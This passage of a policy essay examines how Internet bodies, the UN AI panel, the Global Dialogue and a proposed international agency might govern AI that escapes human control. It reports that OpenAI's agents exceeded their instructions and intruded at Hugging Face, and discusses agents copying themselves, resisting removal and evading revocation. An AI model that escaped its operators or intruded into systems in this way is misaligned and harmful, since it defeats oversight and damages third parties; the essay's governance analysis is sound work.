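The IETF had no power to ban surveillance, but in RFC 7258 it committed to making mass monitoring harder, where possible, through the design of its protocols. The RFC also called for anyone writing a new protocol to have a good answer if asked how they had considered the problem. In the following years, engineers encrypted a great deal of traffic that had been readable in transit, including many domain name look-ups.

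This precedent is attractive for AI because it doesn't require a theory of machine minds. An agent that enters a computer without permission is attacking it, whether the agent is following an instruction, misreading one or pursuing an aim nobody intended. Engineers who share Mueller's doubts about general AI and engineers who fear superintelligence could agree on that. RFC 7258 also treated scale as important in itself. Tapping a line was an old technique, but this monitoring covered almost everyone. Hundreds of agents working together against one company may likewise deserve more attention from protocol designers than a single intruder using the same techniques.

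The comparison is much weaker for remedies. The agencies had to collect data that travelled over protocols the IETF maintained, and encryption made this far more expensive. There is no equivalent of encryption for an agent that its developer can't stop. Whether an agent is under control depends on the agent and its operator, and the traffic usually doesn't show it. Some remedies would conflict with RFC 7258. For example, network operators might look for runaway agents by inspecting everyone's communications, which the IETF classed as an attack.

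The precedent therefore supports a modest rule that would require designers of agent protocols to explain how an agent that ignored its operator might misuse the protocol, and how others could identify the agent and cut it off. Such a rule would address the difficulty with revocation that Dingle raised in Vienna, and the IETF could apply it without defining superintelligence. The precedent doesn't justify an RFC that declares uncontrolled AI an attack and promises to defeat it.

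Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote RFC 7258, was cautious about agentproto at the same session. He worried that the authorisation information passing between agents would be very complicated, and that nobody had shown that it could be handled safely. He suggested that the group wait for others to produce a working demonstration before deciding which gaps to fill.

### Whether standards would speed the spread of agents

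Farrell's caution was about security, but there is a broader reason to wait. A common protocol lets agents work with other companies' agents, which makes them more useful, so more companies will deploy them. If agents are dangerous, a failure can then spread through more connections. Income from agents also helps pay for developing stronger models.

Supporters of the standards openly want agents to be used more widely. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an opinion post by one of the organisers, describes building blocks that would "accelerate the full potential of agents". Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* quotes the US standards agency's concern that a lack of confidence in agents could lead to "stunted adoption". Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known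 for its work on passkeys, began work on agents partly to avoid gaps that might slow agentic commerce.

One reply is that agents are spreading anyway. Suhas Nandakumar told the Vienna session that there were already dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of sending messages, and that their handling of keys left security gaps. If the IETF did nothing, companies would probably keep deploying agents through private interfaces that are harder for outsiders to examine. This is a good reason to write some standards, but a poor one for writing them all at once, because a directory that lets any agent find any other mostly extends what agents can do, whereas limited permissions and reliable revocation help people restrain them.

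The IETF could therefore finish its work on permissions, revocation and ownership before it standardised discovery across the whole Internet. Rosenberg's plan to keep discovery within one organisation would have a similar effect, although he proposed it for technical reasons. Either approach would delay Internet-wide discovery only briefly, because DNS-AID already has working code and anyone can use it without the IETF's approval. Cullen Jennings, who has helped lead the work behind agentproto, thought the IETF's rigour on security and privacy was a reason to do the work there. But he also said some uses of agents may not be possible with reasonable security today. For those uses, a published warning might be more valuable than a protocol.

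## Bodies built for AI: the UN panel, the Global Dialogue and a proposed agency

The IETF can make AI agents easier to identify and cut off, but it isn't its engineers' job to judge whether AI as a whole is getting out of hand. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to review the evidence on AI in general and a yearly meeting to discuss it. Neither can give orders to AI companies, so some people want an international agency that would have inspectors and work only to prevent a catastrophe. If these institutions work well, there is less reason to ask an Internet body to deal with superintelligence.

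### Resolution 79/325

Resolution 79/325 set up both the panel and the Global Dialogue. CyberScoop reported that the panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and that the UN has to keep the membership geographically balanced. More than 2,600 people applied, according to DENIC. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nominated the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Seven are from Africa. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a member who works for a government or a company is not supposed to speak for it.

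Each year the panel must assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. This wording gives it a much firmer basis than any Internet body has for writing about superintelligence, because it covers AI risks that don't involve the Internet or don't exist yet.

The resolution also requires the panel's report to be useful for policy without prescribing any. The panel can write that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of system, but it can't tell governments to license the companies that build one. It is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses other people's research. The AI panel has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results, so its account of the most advanced systems depends heavily on what their developers choose to publish.

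The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss it. The Dialogue's two co-chairs then write a non-binding summary. A United Nations page matches the Dialogue's themes to the tasks in its mandate, which include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight". Human oversight is the most relevant to runaway AI, but the phrase applies equally to a doctor checking a computer's diagnosis.

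Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Guterres told delegates in July that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening. He added that AI "does not respect that line", because armies use the same models and chips. He also called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

The exclusion leaves a serious gap for singularity-type risk. A state that automated AI research inside a defence programme might start an intelligence explosion that neither UN body could discuss in any detail, even though the state would have a strong motive to continue. The gap is smaller for commercial models, because the panel can examine their capabilities and leave their use in weapons to other UN talks.

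### The vote on the panel's members

Guy Ryder, a senior UN official, told the Dialogue that 193 countries had decided to hold it. Agreement had already weakened by February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. DENIC says Ukraine also voted against, but links to a statement in which Ukraine explains why it abstained. Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, who directs an AI research institute at Sberbank in Moscow.

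The United States objected to the idea of international authority over AI, as it later did at the ITU. At a summit in India that month, Michael Kratsios of the White House dismissed the Global Dialogue as a bureaucratic monster. The United States still sent a speaker, Katie Strickland, to the Dialogue. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the final afternoon, records her argument that industry, unlike government, knows the state and direction of AI development, so voluntary cooperation between the two is the only approach "agile enough" for AI security.

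Supporters of the panel would accept that companies know more than governments, but they could draw the opposite conclusion. If only the companies know how dangerous their systems are, a government that relies on voluntary cooperation learns only what the companies are willing to tell it. Strickland's point about speed is stronger, since a UN body that reports once a year is poorly suited to emergencies.

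The vote could not stop the panel, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly. The panel's practical effect depends on whether American companies cooperate. Several seem willing to deal with the UN in some form. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in a keynote speech in Geneva that AI had "raced forward" over the past year while its governance had not kept pace.

### The panel's first report

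The panel met in Madrid in April 2026 and published its first report on 1 July. Some delegates called the findings preliminary, which is fair for a new group that had less than three months between that meeting and publication. DENIC describes the report as 50 pages on seven areas, from AI research and the economy to child protection and governance. Security shares an area with the environment. Loss of control has no area of its own, but it is one of the main subjects of a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio and published earlier in the year. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

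The panel did address control. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the Dialogue the report makes clear that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. His institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a reason to emphasise this finding. But Estonia's UN ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue, described the report similarly, saying that AI capabilities were advancing faster than people's ability to verify and govern them, and that many countries could not test or audit these systems.

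Tammsaar also called the report the "minimum consensus" of its authors. Forty experts from different disciplines and countries will usually agree on less than the most worried of them believe, so a statement they all accept is harder to dismiss. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told delegates to treat the panel's findings as the minimum they should be concerned about.

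A lack of reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems doesn't show that such systems exist, or that they would try to escape if they did. Bengio and colleagues had found too little evidence to say how today's systems might come to threaten human control. The two findings are compatible, and both are reasons to learn more before relying on such systems.

### Evidence that arrives too late

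In its best-known passage, the panel wrote that policymakers need evidence for important decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". Research takes months or years, and new systems arrive while researchers are still studying the previous ones.

How much this matters depends on whether people can reverse the harm. If governments wait for good evidence that cloned voices help fraudsters, some people will lose money before a parliament passes a law and the losses fall. But the proof that an AI system can escape all human control may be a system that has already escaped, if governments wait for it. Acting early is also risky, because officials who regulate a technology before they understand it may restrict something harmless and miss the real problem.

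The Dialogue closed on 7 July, and four days later OpenAI's agents began their intrusion at Hugging Face. The intrusion provided some of the best evidence so far of how agents behave when they exceed their instructions, but it came too late for either the report or the meeting. The panel's next report is due in April 2027 and the next Dialogue in May. Tallinn complained that AI would soon change every month and then every week, while governance worked "on a yearly basis".

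Governments can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how they would respond to particular evidence. They might agree, for example, that a company must stop a training run if independent testers find that the model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. They could agree to this without proof that such a model was coming. The panel could help, without prescribing policy, by listing the observations its members would regard as warning signs.

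The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records a related approach from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies. He told the session on safety that he wanted controlled testing and staged deployment, so that developers discover a risk before a system is in wide use. This would work well for most products but would do little about a system that becomes dangerous during training, before deployment.

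The panel seems to favour some early action. Tammsaar said it had asked governments not to wait for certainty. That is close to a policy recommendation from a body that is not allowed to make any, but its members probably could not have described the timing problem honestly without suggesting that waiting has drawbacks.

### Long-run risk at the first Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Before the meeting, in the UN News article *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Kawamori (2026) presented the main question as whether AI could benefit everyone safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm.

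Guterres came closest to that description on the first morning. He said that institutions built to govern machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide", and that some steps were irreversible. He asked for common safety baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify them. In the United Nations text of the speech, he also calls AI an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". But much of his speech was about children, inequality, false information and data centres' electricity use.

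Tallinn spoke most directly about runaway AI, in the last panel of the second day. He told delegates that the leading companies were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement and giving their machines more autonomy to do so. That autonomy makes the machines useful but harder to control. Even the companies' leaders would like to slow down, he said, but commercial and geopolitical competition prevents them. He thought international pressure could help them all move at a safer pace.

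Few governments took up the subject. None of the 27 speakers in the governmental session on the afternoon of 7 July described AI escaping human control, though several mentioned control in general terms. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted AI to "remain a tool in human hands". Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental group, towards a study for a global treaty on AI risks. Austria's representative, who spoke later from the floor, called for a binding framework, arguing that good intentions don't stop harm. Romania's representative wanted people to keep the final decision wherever AI's destructive potential was greatest, and welcomed talks between the leading AI powers.

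Most of the ministers talked about electricity, Internet connections, computing power and skills. Uganda's minister said Africa had less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Malawi's described a choice between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind. As in the IGF's policy network on AI, when people whom the summits usually leave out had a chance to speak, they raised other priorities.

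Tallinn tried to connect the two agendas by arguing that countries without AI companies will suffer along with everyone else if control of AI fails, so helping them assess AI systems is part of governing the risk. He is right that they are exposed, but his argument is weaker as a guide to spending, because a country with a limited budget may get more from a reliable power supply than from a team that evaluates frontier models.

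Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, offered a more practical compromise. She told the safety session that people should use precaution, on the advice of independent experts, to address the most severe risks and protect the most vulnerable groups. Governments could then limit precaution to a few subjects and wait for evidence on the rest.

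#### What reached the summary

Officials said less about the long-run risk as they condensed the discussion. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation, who moderated Tallinn's panel, summed it up as a need for flexible rules, inclusion, practical results and better links between forums. She also kept the word "urgency", which was Tallinn's answer when she asked what delegates should take to New York. His reason was the speed of AI development. Her summary left out loss of control, which he had raised earlier in the panel.

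The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights with particular attention to children, and the need for international cooperation. The list mentions risks in general but not catastrophe or loss of control.

A list of converging views favours subjects that many speakers raised and few disputed, such as protecting children, so it doesn't show that delegates rejected Tallinn's warning. The method suits a first meeting whose organisers hope everyone will come back, but it is a poor way to pass on a minority's warning, and early warnings of unfamiliar dangers usually come from a minority.

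### An agency with one task

Three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed a very different institution in a May 2023 blog post. They wanted an international authority for superintelligence projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The authority could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use. The three thought it should concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. OpenAI would benefit from a narrow agency that left most of the company's products alone, but that doesn't make the design bad.

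The member states of such an agency might agree on a short list of dangers, such as AI research that continues without human supervision. Companies would declare their largest data centres and training runs, and inspectors would check the declarations against chip sales records, electricity use and the computers themselves. If inspectors found a large undeclared run, they would report it to the members, who would decide whether to cut off the company's supply of chips or take some other action.

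The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers led by Jerome Glenn, takes a more gradual approach to creating an agency. Glenn chaired an expert panel that reported in 2025 to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, which would consider an observatory to track progress and give early warnings, international certification of safe systems, a framework convention, and a study of whether a UN agency for AGI was feasible. In a framework convention, states agree on general aims and add detailed rules later. The panel also wanted countries to share AGI's benefits, which made its programme much broader than OpenAI's.

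#### Why governments might accept a narrow mandate

Governments disagree about privacy, free speech and whether AI should replace workers, but no government gains from an AI system that nobody controls, even if the system is its own. Scientists who met in Venice relied on this shared interest in a statement quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They said that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity", and that countries should therefore work towards global governance of these risks.

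A narrow mandate also gives governments less to fear from the agency. The ICANN community limited ICANN's mission partly so that nobody would gain much by capturing the organization, and the same reasoning applies to an AI agency. A state that worries about censorship might accept inspectors who are allowed to look for unsupervised AI research but not to regulate what chatbots tell the public.

The number of essential members is small too. Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, told the safety session that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. She said the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters that year, and China another 15%. An agreement between these two countries would cover most of the places where an intelligence explosion could begin.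 But Bogantes presented the figures as a problem, because the countries with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks people measure.

#### What stands in the way

Verification is the main technical difficulty. Nuclear inspectors look for rare materials that leave physical traces. A large data centre is easy to find, but from the outside a training run for a medical model may look much like one for a system that improves itself. Inspectors would need to see the software and perhaps the model, which companies and governments guard closely. They would also need access to military computers, because a state could otherwise move the forbidden work into a defence programme. The resolution on the UN panel avoided this problem by excluding military AI, but an agency that did the same could not check whether a state had moved work in this way.

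The member states would also have to agree on definitions. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the safety session that when his company used AI to match different countries' rules, it found that "transparency" meant explaining the model under one standard and keeping detailed records under European law. Words such as "autonomous" and "supervised" would probably cause similar trouble, and the disagreements would be more serious once inspections began.

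Getting states to consent to the agency would be even harder. The United States opposes international authority over AI, and its representative told the Dialogue that only voluntary cooperation would work. China supports the UN as the main forum but has also started its own organisation. If the agency referred violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA can, either country could veto action against itself. The mutual suspicion that makes it hard to agree on a pause would also make it hard to agree on an agency.

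A narrow agency might also give other countries little reason to join. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine and energy, so states without weapons benefit from belonging. An agency that only prevented catastrophe would inspect its members without offering them such benefits. Pakistan's minister told the Dialogue that inclusion without investment was "an empty promise", and Indonesia's asked for "capacity before compliance". If countries like these stayed out, it would matter little at first, while two countries have most of the computers, but it would matter more if companies moved their data centres to states outside the agreement. The limited mandate that might attract Washington and Beijing could therefore leave the agency with too few members later, unless a separate fund provided the benefits.

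An AI agency could also take years to set up. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the IAEA didn't begin work until 1957, and its powers were weaker than those in the original plan. A similar delay would make an AI agency irrelevant to anything that happened in the next few years. This concern resembles the panel's warning about evidence, because governments may refuse to create the agency until an incident frightens them, possibly the one the agency was supposed to prevent.

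China has shown that an AI organisation can start much faster. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By the end of August it had 38 members, DENIC reports, including Russia, Brazil and Kenya. No Western state had joined. The treaty is nine pages long and gives companies and civil society no role. The organisation aims to make AI safe and beneficial, and above all to help developing countries build their own systems. China could move quickly because it did not ask rivals to open their laboratories to one another, as an agency meant to prevent catastrophe would have to.

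The obstacles are a better reason to start small than to give up. States could share reports of serious incidents before agreeing to inspections. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that incident sharing was already a topic at a summit France hosted in 2026. Shared reports would not stop a determined state from hiding an intelligence explosion, but they would give inspectors a starting point if governments later appointed any.

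### What is left for Internet bodies

If the UN panel becomes a trusted source on advanced AI, the IGF won't need to judge how likely loss of control is. If an agency ever inspects frontier laboratories, there will be little reason to seek a similar power in ICANN's contracts. Internet bodies would still need to deal with AI that acts on the network. The panel is not well equipped to do this, because its only Internet specialist is Ressa, a former co-chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel. The proposal to exchange liaisons with the IGF is one response to this lack of expertise.

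Delegates in Geneva described some of this work without assigning it to anyone. Bogantes said that AI agents would need verifiable identities, traceable authority to act for someone, machine-readable permissions, auditable records and effective revocation. Engineers at the IETF are already working on much of that list. Bogantes also wanted governments to agree on shared terms and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue. Engineers can define the report format, but governments or companies would have to decide which incidents to report and to whom.

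The IGF would keep a role as the more open forum. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that non-governmental groups needed accreditation for the Dialogue and that nobody could attend solely as an individual. Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer who co-chaired the session on human rights, said that some invited participants, including an AI worker, had missed it because they could not get visas. People also have trouble getting visas for IGF meetings, but an unaffiliated researcher can join the IGF's policy network on AI from home.

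Two speakers wanted closer ties with Internet governance. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes human rights in the technology industry, invited the delegates to the IGF in Nairobi and said that AI governance was "not starting from scratch". Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international civil society network, asked the UN to build on its existing Internet processes rather than replace them. He was uneasy that governments were rushing into AI governance while "still working hard on getting digital governance right". Both were mainly concerned with rights and participation, and neither suggested that Internet bodies restrain a runaway AI.

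The UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue don't yet have a secure future, unlike the IGF, which is permanent. In autumn 2027 the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and decide how to continue with both bodies. By then the panel should have published a second report and the Dialogue should have met twice. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so the decision will fall to the member states and a new Secretary-General. They could keep both bodies as they are, give the panel more resources, or let one or both end.

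If the panel and the Dialogue ended, the IGF would be the obvious UN forum to continue the open discussion. It could invite some of the same experts and keep hearing from countries without AI companies, but it could not replace the panel's yearly assessment unless somebody paid scientists to write one. Bengio's other review might partly replace that assessment, though it concentrates on frontier risks and would leave out much of what developing countries asked for in Geneva.

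If a dedicated agency failed, it would leave a larger gap. No Internet body has inspectors, access to AI laboratories or authority over chips, and discussion at the IGF would not provide them. The work would fall to the governments with laboratories on their territory, subject to whatever checks they accepted from one another.

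## What unclear scope does

If the UN's AI bodies lapse after their 2027 review, people will consult the mandates of Internet bodies to see whether one could take over the work, and they will interpret those mandates differently. Arguments over the mandates often confuse four questions: what the subject is, how far Internet governance reaches, what a body would do about the subject, and when the danger would arrive. Two people can disagree about one of these while believing they disagree about another.

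### Four ambiguities

It is unclear what a proposal covers when "AI" might mean today's software, AGI or superintelligence, as with the American proposal to add "super intelligence" to the ITU's Resolution 214. The choice of term can also imply a policy. Nye (2014), in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, notes that Western governments speak of "cyber security", while Russia and China speak of "information security", which includes censorship. Delegates who agreed to cooperate on "security" might therefore have meant different things by it.

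The field's scope is unclear because "Internet governance" has both a narrow and a broad meaning. The IGF's planners faced this ambiguity when they changed the Nairobi theme from governing intelligence to governing the Internet.

A mandate can be unclear about whether a body may discuss a subject, make recommendations, write standards or make binding decisions. The UN AI Panel, for example, is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it has to judge when a warning becomes a recommendation.

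People notice ambiguity about time least. The Global Dialogue's mandate, for example, mentions "robust human oversight" without a date, so the phrase could mean oversight of today's software or of far more capable systems later.

Suppose an engineer says that superintelligence is "out of scope" for the IETF. She may mean that nobody can define it, that it has nothing to do with protocols, that engineers shouldn't make policy, or that it is too early to write anything useful. A good definition would answer only the first objection. If she is worried about engineers making policy, her colleagues could spend an hour on definitions without addressing her concern.

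### Why negotiators leave scope vague

Vague wording is often deliberate. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) describes what happens when a group of international institutions, which it calls a "regime complex", deals with one issue and none ranks above the others. Its example is the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and plant genes, which at least five sets of international agreements affected. Negotiators who disagreed but faced a public deadline tended to adopt broad wording and leave the details for later.

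Leaving the scope unclear sometimes worked well. In 1989, governments at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a text that left unresolved their disagreement over "common heritage", the principle that plant genes are open to everyone. By 1991, governments had moved towards national ownership, and the disagreement no longer mattered much.

Vague wording on AI could give governments time in the same way. Those that disagree about whether superintelligence is near can still agree to "address emerging risks" and return to the question when they have better evidence. The 2005 definition of Internet governance probably owes some of its success to the phrase "in their respective roles", which governments can accept whether they want more state control or less.

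A broad mandate also lets a forum take up a new issue without its founders' permission. The IGF did this with AI, whereas ICANN would need to amend its bylaws because its community deliberately wrote it a narrow mission. Nye argues that regime complexes make up for their lack of coherence with flexibility, which is useful when technology changes quickly. Loose connections between issues also let governments cooperate on cybercrime while disagreeing about espionage. If they had to settle every digital question in one treaty, a quarrel over censorship could delay an agreement on reporting runaway AI agents.

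However, leaving the details for later works only if there is time to settle them. When the broad rules on plant genes came into conflict, international gene banks didn't know whether they could keep sharing their samples freely. Raustiala and Victor describe how the banks, plant breeders and governments tried several arrangements over about a decade before a new treaty settled much of the problem. Breeders could keep working in the meantime, and bad arrangements could be replaced with better ones. A runaway AI might not allow a decade of trial and error. Vague wording is therefore better suited to present harms than to singularity-type risk, although uncertainty about that risk makes vague wording so tempting.

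### What vagueness costs

Research on regime complexes deals mostly with agreements between states, so it applies less well to the IGF and the IETF, which have no treaty obligations that could conflict. But people still compete for attention, money and influence in these bodies, and that competition causes most of the harm from unclear scope.

#### Duplicated work

DENIC counts seven platforms for discussing AI that have had little contact with one another, including an OECD partnership, a G7 process, the yearly AI summits and the UN's bodies. The count is high, since one of the seven is a papal encyclical, but the lack of contact is a real problem. When ministers from the OECD partnership met in New Delhi in February 2026, they acknowledged the G7's work and the AI summit there but did not mention the UN's work.

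Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* argues that such duplication can last because organisations that compete for resources have little incentive to coordinate. It cites Judith Kelley's research on election monitors, who concentrated on capital cities, where the journalists were, instead of spreading across the countryside. AI forums could likewise fill their programmes with the same few popular subjects while nobody covers the rest.

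Some duplication is useful. Kelley also found that having several monitoring organisations brought in more resources and offered a way around deadlock in any one of them. Similarly, the IGF could partly stand in for the Global Dialogue if the Dialogue became deadlocked.

#### Choosing a favourable forum

Governments also tend to take an issue wherever they expect to do best, which political scientists call forum shopping. Developing countries were strong in the FAO, and in 1983 they used it to have plant genes declared common heritage. The United States preferred the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, where it could offer access to its market in return for stronger patent rules. Raustiala and Victor add that broadly the same governments belonged to the trade organisation, where trade ministries dominated, and to a UN convention on biodiversity, where environment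 ministries did, yet they produced partly conflicting rules in the two. A government's position on AI may similarly depend on whether it sends its telecommunications regulator or its foreign ministry.

A more ambitious strategy is regime shifting, in which governments use one institution to change the rules in another. Alter and Meunier describe how developing countries encouraged the World Health Organization to speak about patents and public health, then cited its statements in trade talks. A government that wanted limits on frontier AI could try to get a warning about loss of control into an IGF summary and quote it at the General Assembly, while an opponent could look elsewhere for a statement about innovation. Both would find this easier in a body with a vague scope.

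How often this happens is uncertain. Alter and Meunier report Christina Davis's suggestion that governments may have fewer chances to choose a forum than scholars imagine. The choice is limited for AI because the bodies have such different powers. In 2026 the United States also opposed AI governance at both the General Assembly and the ITU, which looks more like refusal than forum shopping. Staffing may be the more common problem. A small country with three officials for all digital policy can't follow seven platforms, so overlap probably favours large states and rich companies even when nobody intends it.

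#### Long-run risk crowded out

When an agenda says only "AI risk", speakers can discuss whatever they know best. A summary in Digital Watch's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Responsible Governance* lists four levels of risk presented to a panel meant to be about AGI: familiar threats such as privacy and security, effects on health, effects on society such as children's development, and large-scale consequences for democracy and geopolitics. Most of these would also have suited a session on social media, though the panellists did discuss mechanisms of control as well.

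Slides from The Millennium Project (2026) describe a more deliberate kind of crowding out. They report that some members of one group pushed back against "hypothetical" subjects, so AI deception would be mentioned, but not loss of control as a plausible consequence of it. The slides attribute the pushback to ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry. The Millennium Project campaigns for action on AGI, so this is one side's account, and the members who objected might say they were only keeping to the evidence.

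Long-run risk may also be neglected because it falls partly within everyone's remit. Alter and Meunier cite research by Charli Carpenter, who found that campaigning organisations can neglect an important cause because it crosses too many of their fields for any of them to make it their own. Runaway AI involves computer security, weapons, labour and human rights, so an organisation specialising in one of these might reasonably prefer a cause for which it would get the credit.

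When a forum never discusses long-run risk because its agenda was vague, it hasn't made a choice that anyone can challenge. None of this shows that the subject deserves more time than it gets.

#### Nobody in charge

Overlapping institutions make it harder to tell who is responsible for a problem. Joanna Kulesza, a law professor, gives an example in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026). Criminal lawyers discuss online wrongdoing in terms of offences, evidence and jurisdiction, while technical bodies discuss the same conduct as abuse prevention, security or compliance with contracts. The two groups hardly refer to each other's discussions, and the companies that run the infrastructure have to satisfy both.

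An AI agent that had escaped its developer's control and was robbing bank customers would cause the same confusion. The police might treat it as fraud, a registrar as phishing and the developer as a failed safety test. Each could do its part well and assume that somebody else was looking for the remaining copies of the agent.

Raymond (2016), in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance*, proposes a "responsibility to troubleshoot" as a hedge against costly disruption. He argues that many public and private actors carry out the rules for cyberspace, with no guarantee that the system will develop in a way that keeps the Internet stable. The idea suits runaway agents, because people could start repairing the damage before agreeing on who was at fault. But a responsibility that everyone shares can still fail if nobody has agreed to act first.

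### A session on loss of control

Suppose a researcher proposes an IGF workshop called "Loss of control of AI", covering both agents that escape onto other people's computers and AI systems that do research inside their developer's data centre with little supervision. The IGF call for proposals defines a workshop as a session on a specific Internet governance topic and repeats the broad 2005 definition of Internet governance, so that definition officially applies to her proposal. But under the IGF's review rules (IGF, 2026), MAG members rank proposals individually, partly on relevance to the year's theme. Members who privately hold a narrow view of the field could rank her proposal low without having to argue for that view.

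Her session would fare as follows under each definition.

| Action | Narrow definition (names, addresses and protocols) | Broad definition (the Internet's evolution and use) | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss | Only how an escaped agent uses names, addresses and protocols | Escaped agents, clearly; research inside a data centre, arguably, as an emerging issue | Yes, for most of the session |
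| Recommend | The IGF could suggest that protocol designers make an agent's permissions easier to revoke | It could also suggest that AI companies report escapes | Yes |
| Standardise | Not at the IGF; the IETF could write a format for identifying agents and contacting their operators | The same | No |
| Decide | No; the IGF makes no binding decisions, and ICANN must keep to its mission | The same | No |

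The definition strongly affects what people may discuss but has little effect on what anyone can impose. Winning the argument over the broad definition would therefore gain little for opponents who fear that a UN body would regulate AI laboratories, or for supporters who hope to restrain those laboratories. Both would do better to argue about which actions a body may take.

The answer can also depend on which AI systems the session covers and whether they exist yet. If the researcher limited her session to agents already in use, even a narrow reader could accept the part about protocols. If she changed the title to "Superintelligence", a narrow reader would probably reject everything, since nobody knows which protocols such a system would use. A broad reader has less reason to reject a topic just because it concerns the future, because the 2005 definition includes the Internet's "evolution".

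### A clearer scope statement

The obvious remedy is to rewrite the mandates, but this is likely to fail where it is most needed. Alter and Meunier argue that states clear up ambiguous rules when they want similar things and block attempts to do so when they don't. A workshop is much easier, because no government has to sign it. The researcher could replace her title with a short statement:

> This session will discuss how people can detect, identify and stop AI agents that act on the Internet outside their operators' control. It covers agents in use today and more capable ones that may appear in the next ten years. It will not negotiate recommendations. The organisers will send a summary to the UN AI Panel.

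The wording works in at least two cases. A speaker who wanted to spend the hour on criminals using chatbots for scams would be off topic, because the criminals are still in control. A diplomat who feared a new regulation could point to the third sentence.

OpenAI's lapse in the Hugging Face break-in was temporary, and definitions of loss of control differ on whether a temporary lapse counts. The statement should say that it includes brief losses, or the speakers may spend their time arguing about the term.

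The last sentence has a different problem. If the session found a flaw in the way agents prove their identity, the UN AI Panel could write about it but couldn't fix it, while the IETF might be able to. Sending all the findings to both bodies would let each assume that the other was dealing with them, so the organisers should divide the findings by kind. Neither body would have to reply, but a promise to publish any response would at least let people see if one hadn't.

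Raustiala and Victor suggest one more addition. Negotiators sometimes insert a "savings clause", which states that a new agreement leaves an older one untouched. Lawyers disagree about how well these clauses work in treaties. A workshop summary has no legal force anyway, but a similar sentence might reassure people who worry about mandate stretching. The revised version would read:

> This session will discuss how people can detect, identify and stop AI agents that act on the Internet outside their operators' control, even briefly. It covers today's agents and more capable ones that may appear in the next ten years. It will not negotiate recommendations, and its summary will not change any body's mandate. Within a month, the organisers will send evidence about the danger to the UN AI Panel and technical problems to the IETF, and they will publish any replies.

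This wording leaves out AI research inside a data centre, so people who worry most about an intelligence explosion could fairly complain that it excludes the main danger. But they would know this before the session and could propose another session with the UN AI Panel as the only recipient. The MAG might reject that proposal as too far from the Internet, but it would be rejecting a definite subject, and the researcher could take it to another forum. Under the original title, she might have got her workshop but had only ten minutes at the end to discuss the subject.

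The same precision could be harmful in a founding text. If governments had tried in 2005 to list every technology the IGF might discuss, they would almost certainly have left out AI agents, and they might not have agreed on a forum at all. Session organisers can be specific without renegotiating the Tunis Agenda. The call for the IGF's pilot labs, which CADE reported, already does part of this.

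## Which forum suits which task

Even an IGF workshop with a clear scope has to send its findings to someone who can use them. Engineers at the IETF can fix a protocol flaw that the speakers find, but no Internet body can act on a conclusion that a company should stop a training run. Advanced AI creates several tasks, and a quality that makes a forum good at one can make it bad at another.

### Eight tasks

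The risk that AI will escape human control calls for at least eight kinds of work:

- assessing evidence, including which observations should count as warnings
- public debate about which risks are acceptable and who gets to decide
- incident reporting, so that people outside a company learn when its systems have escaped or come close to it
- technical standards that let websites identify AI agents, limit their permissions and cut them off
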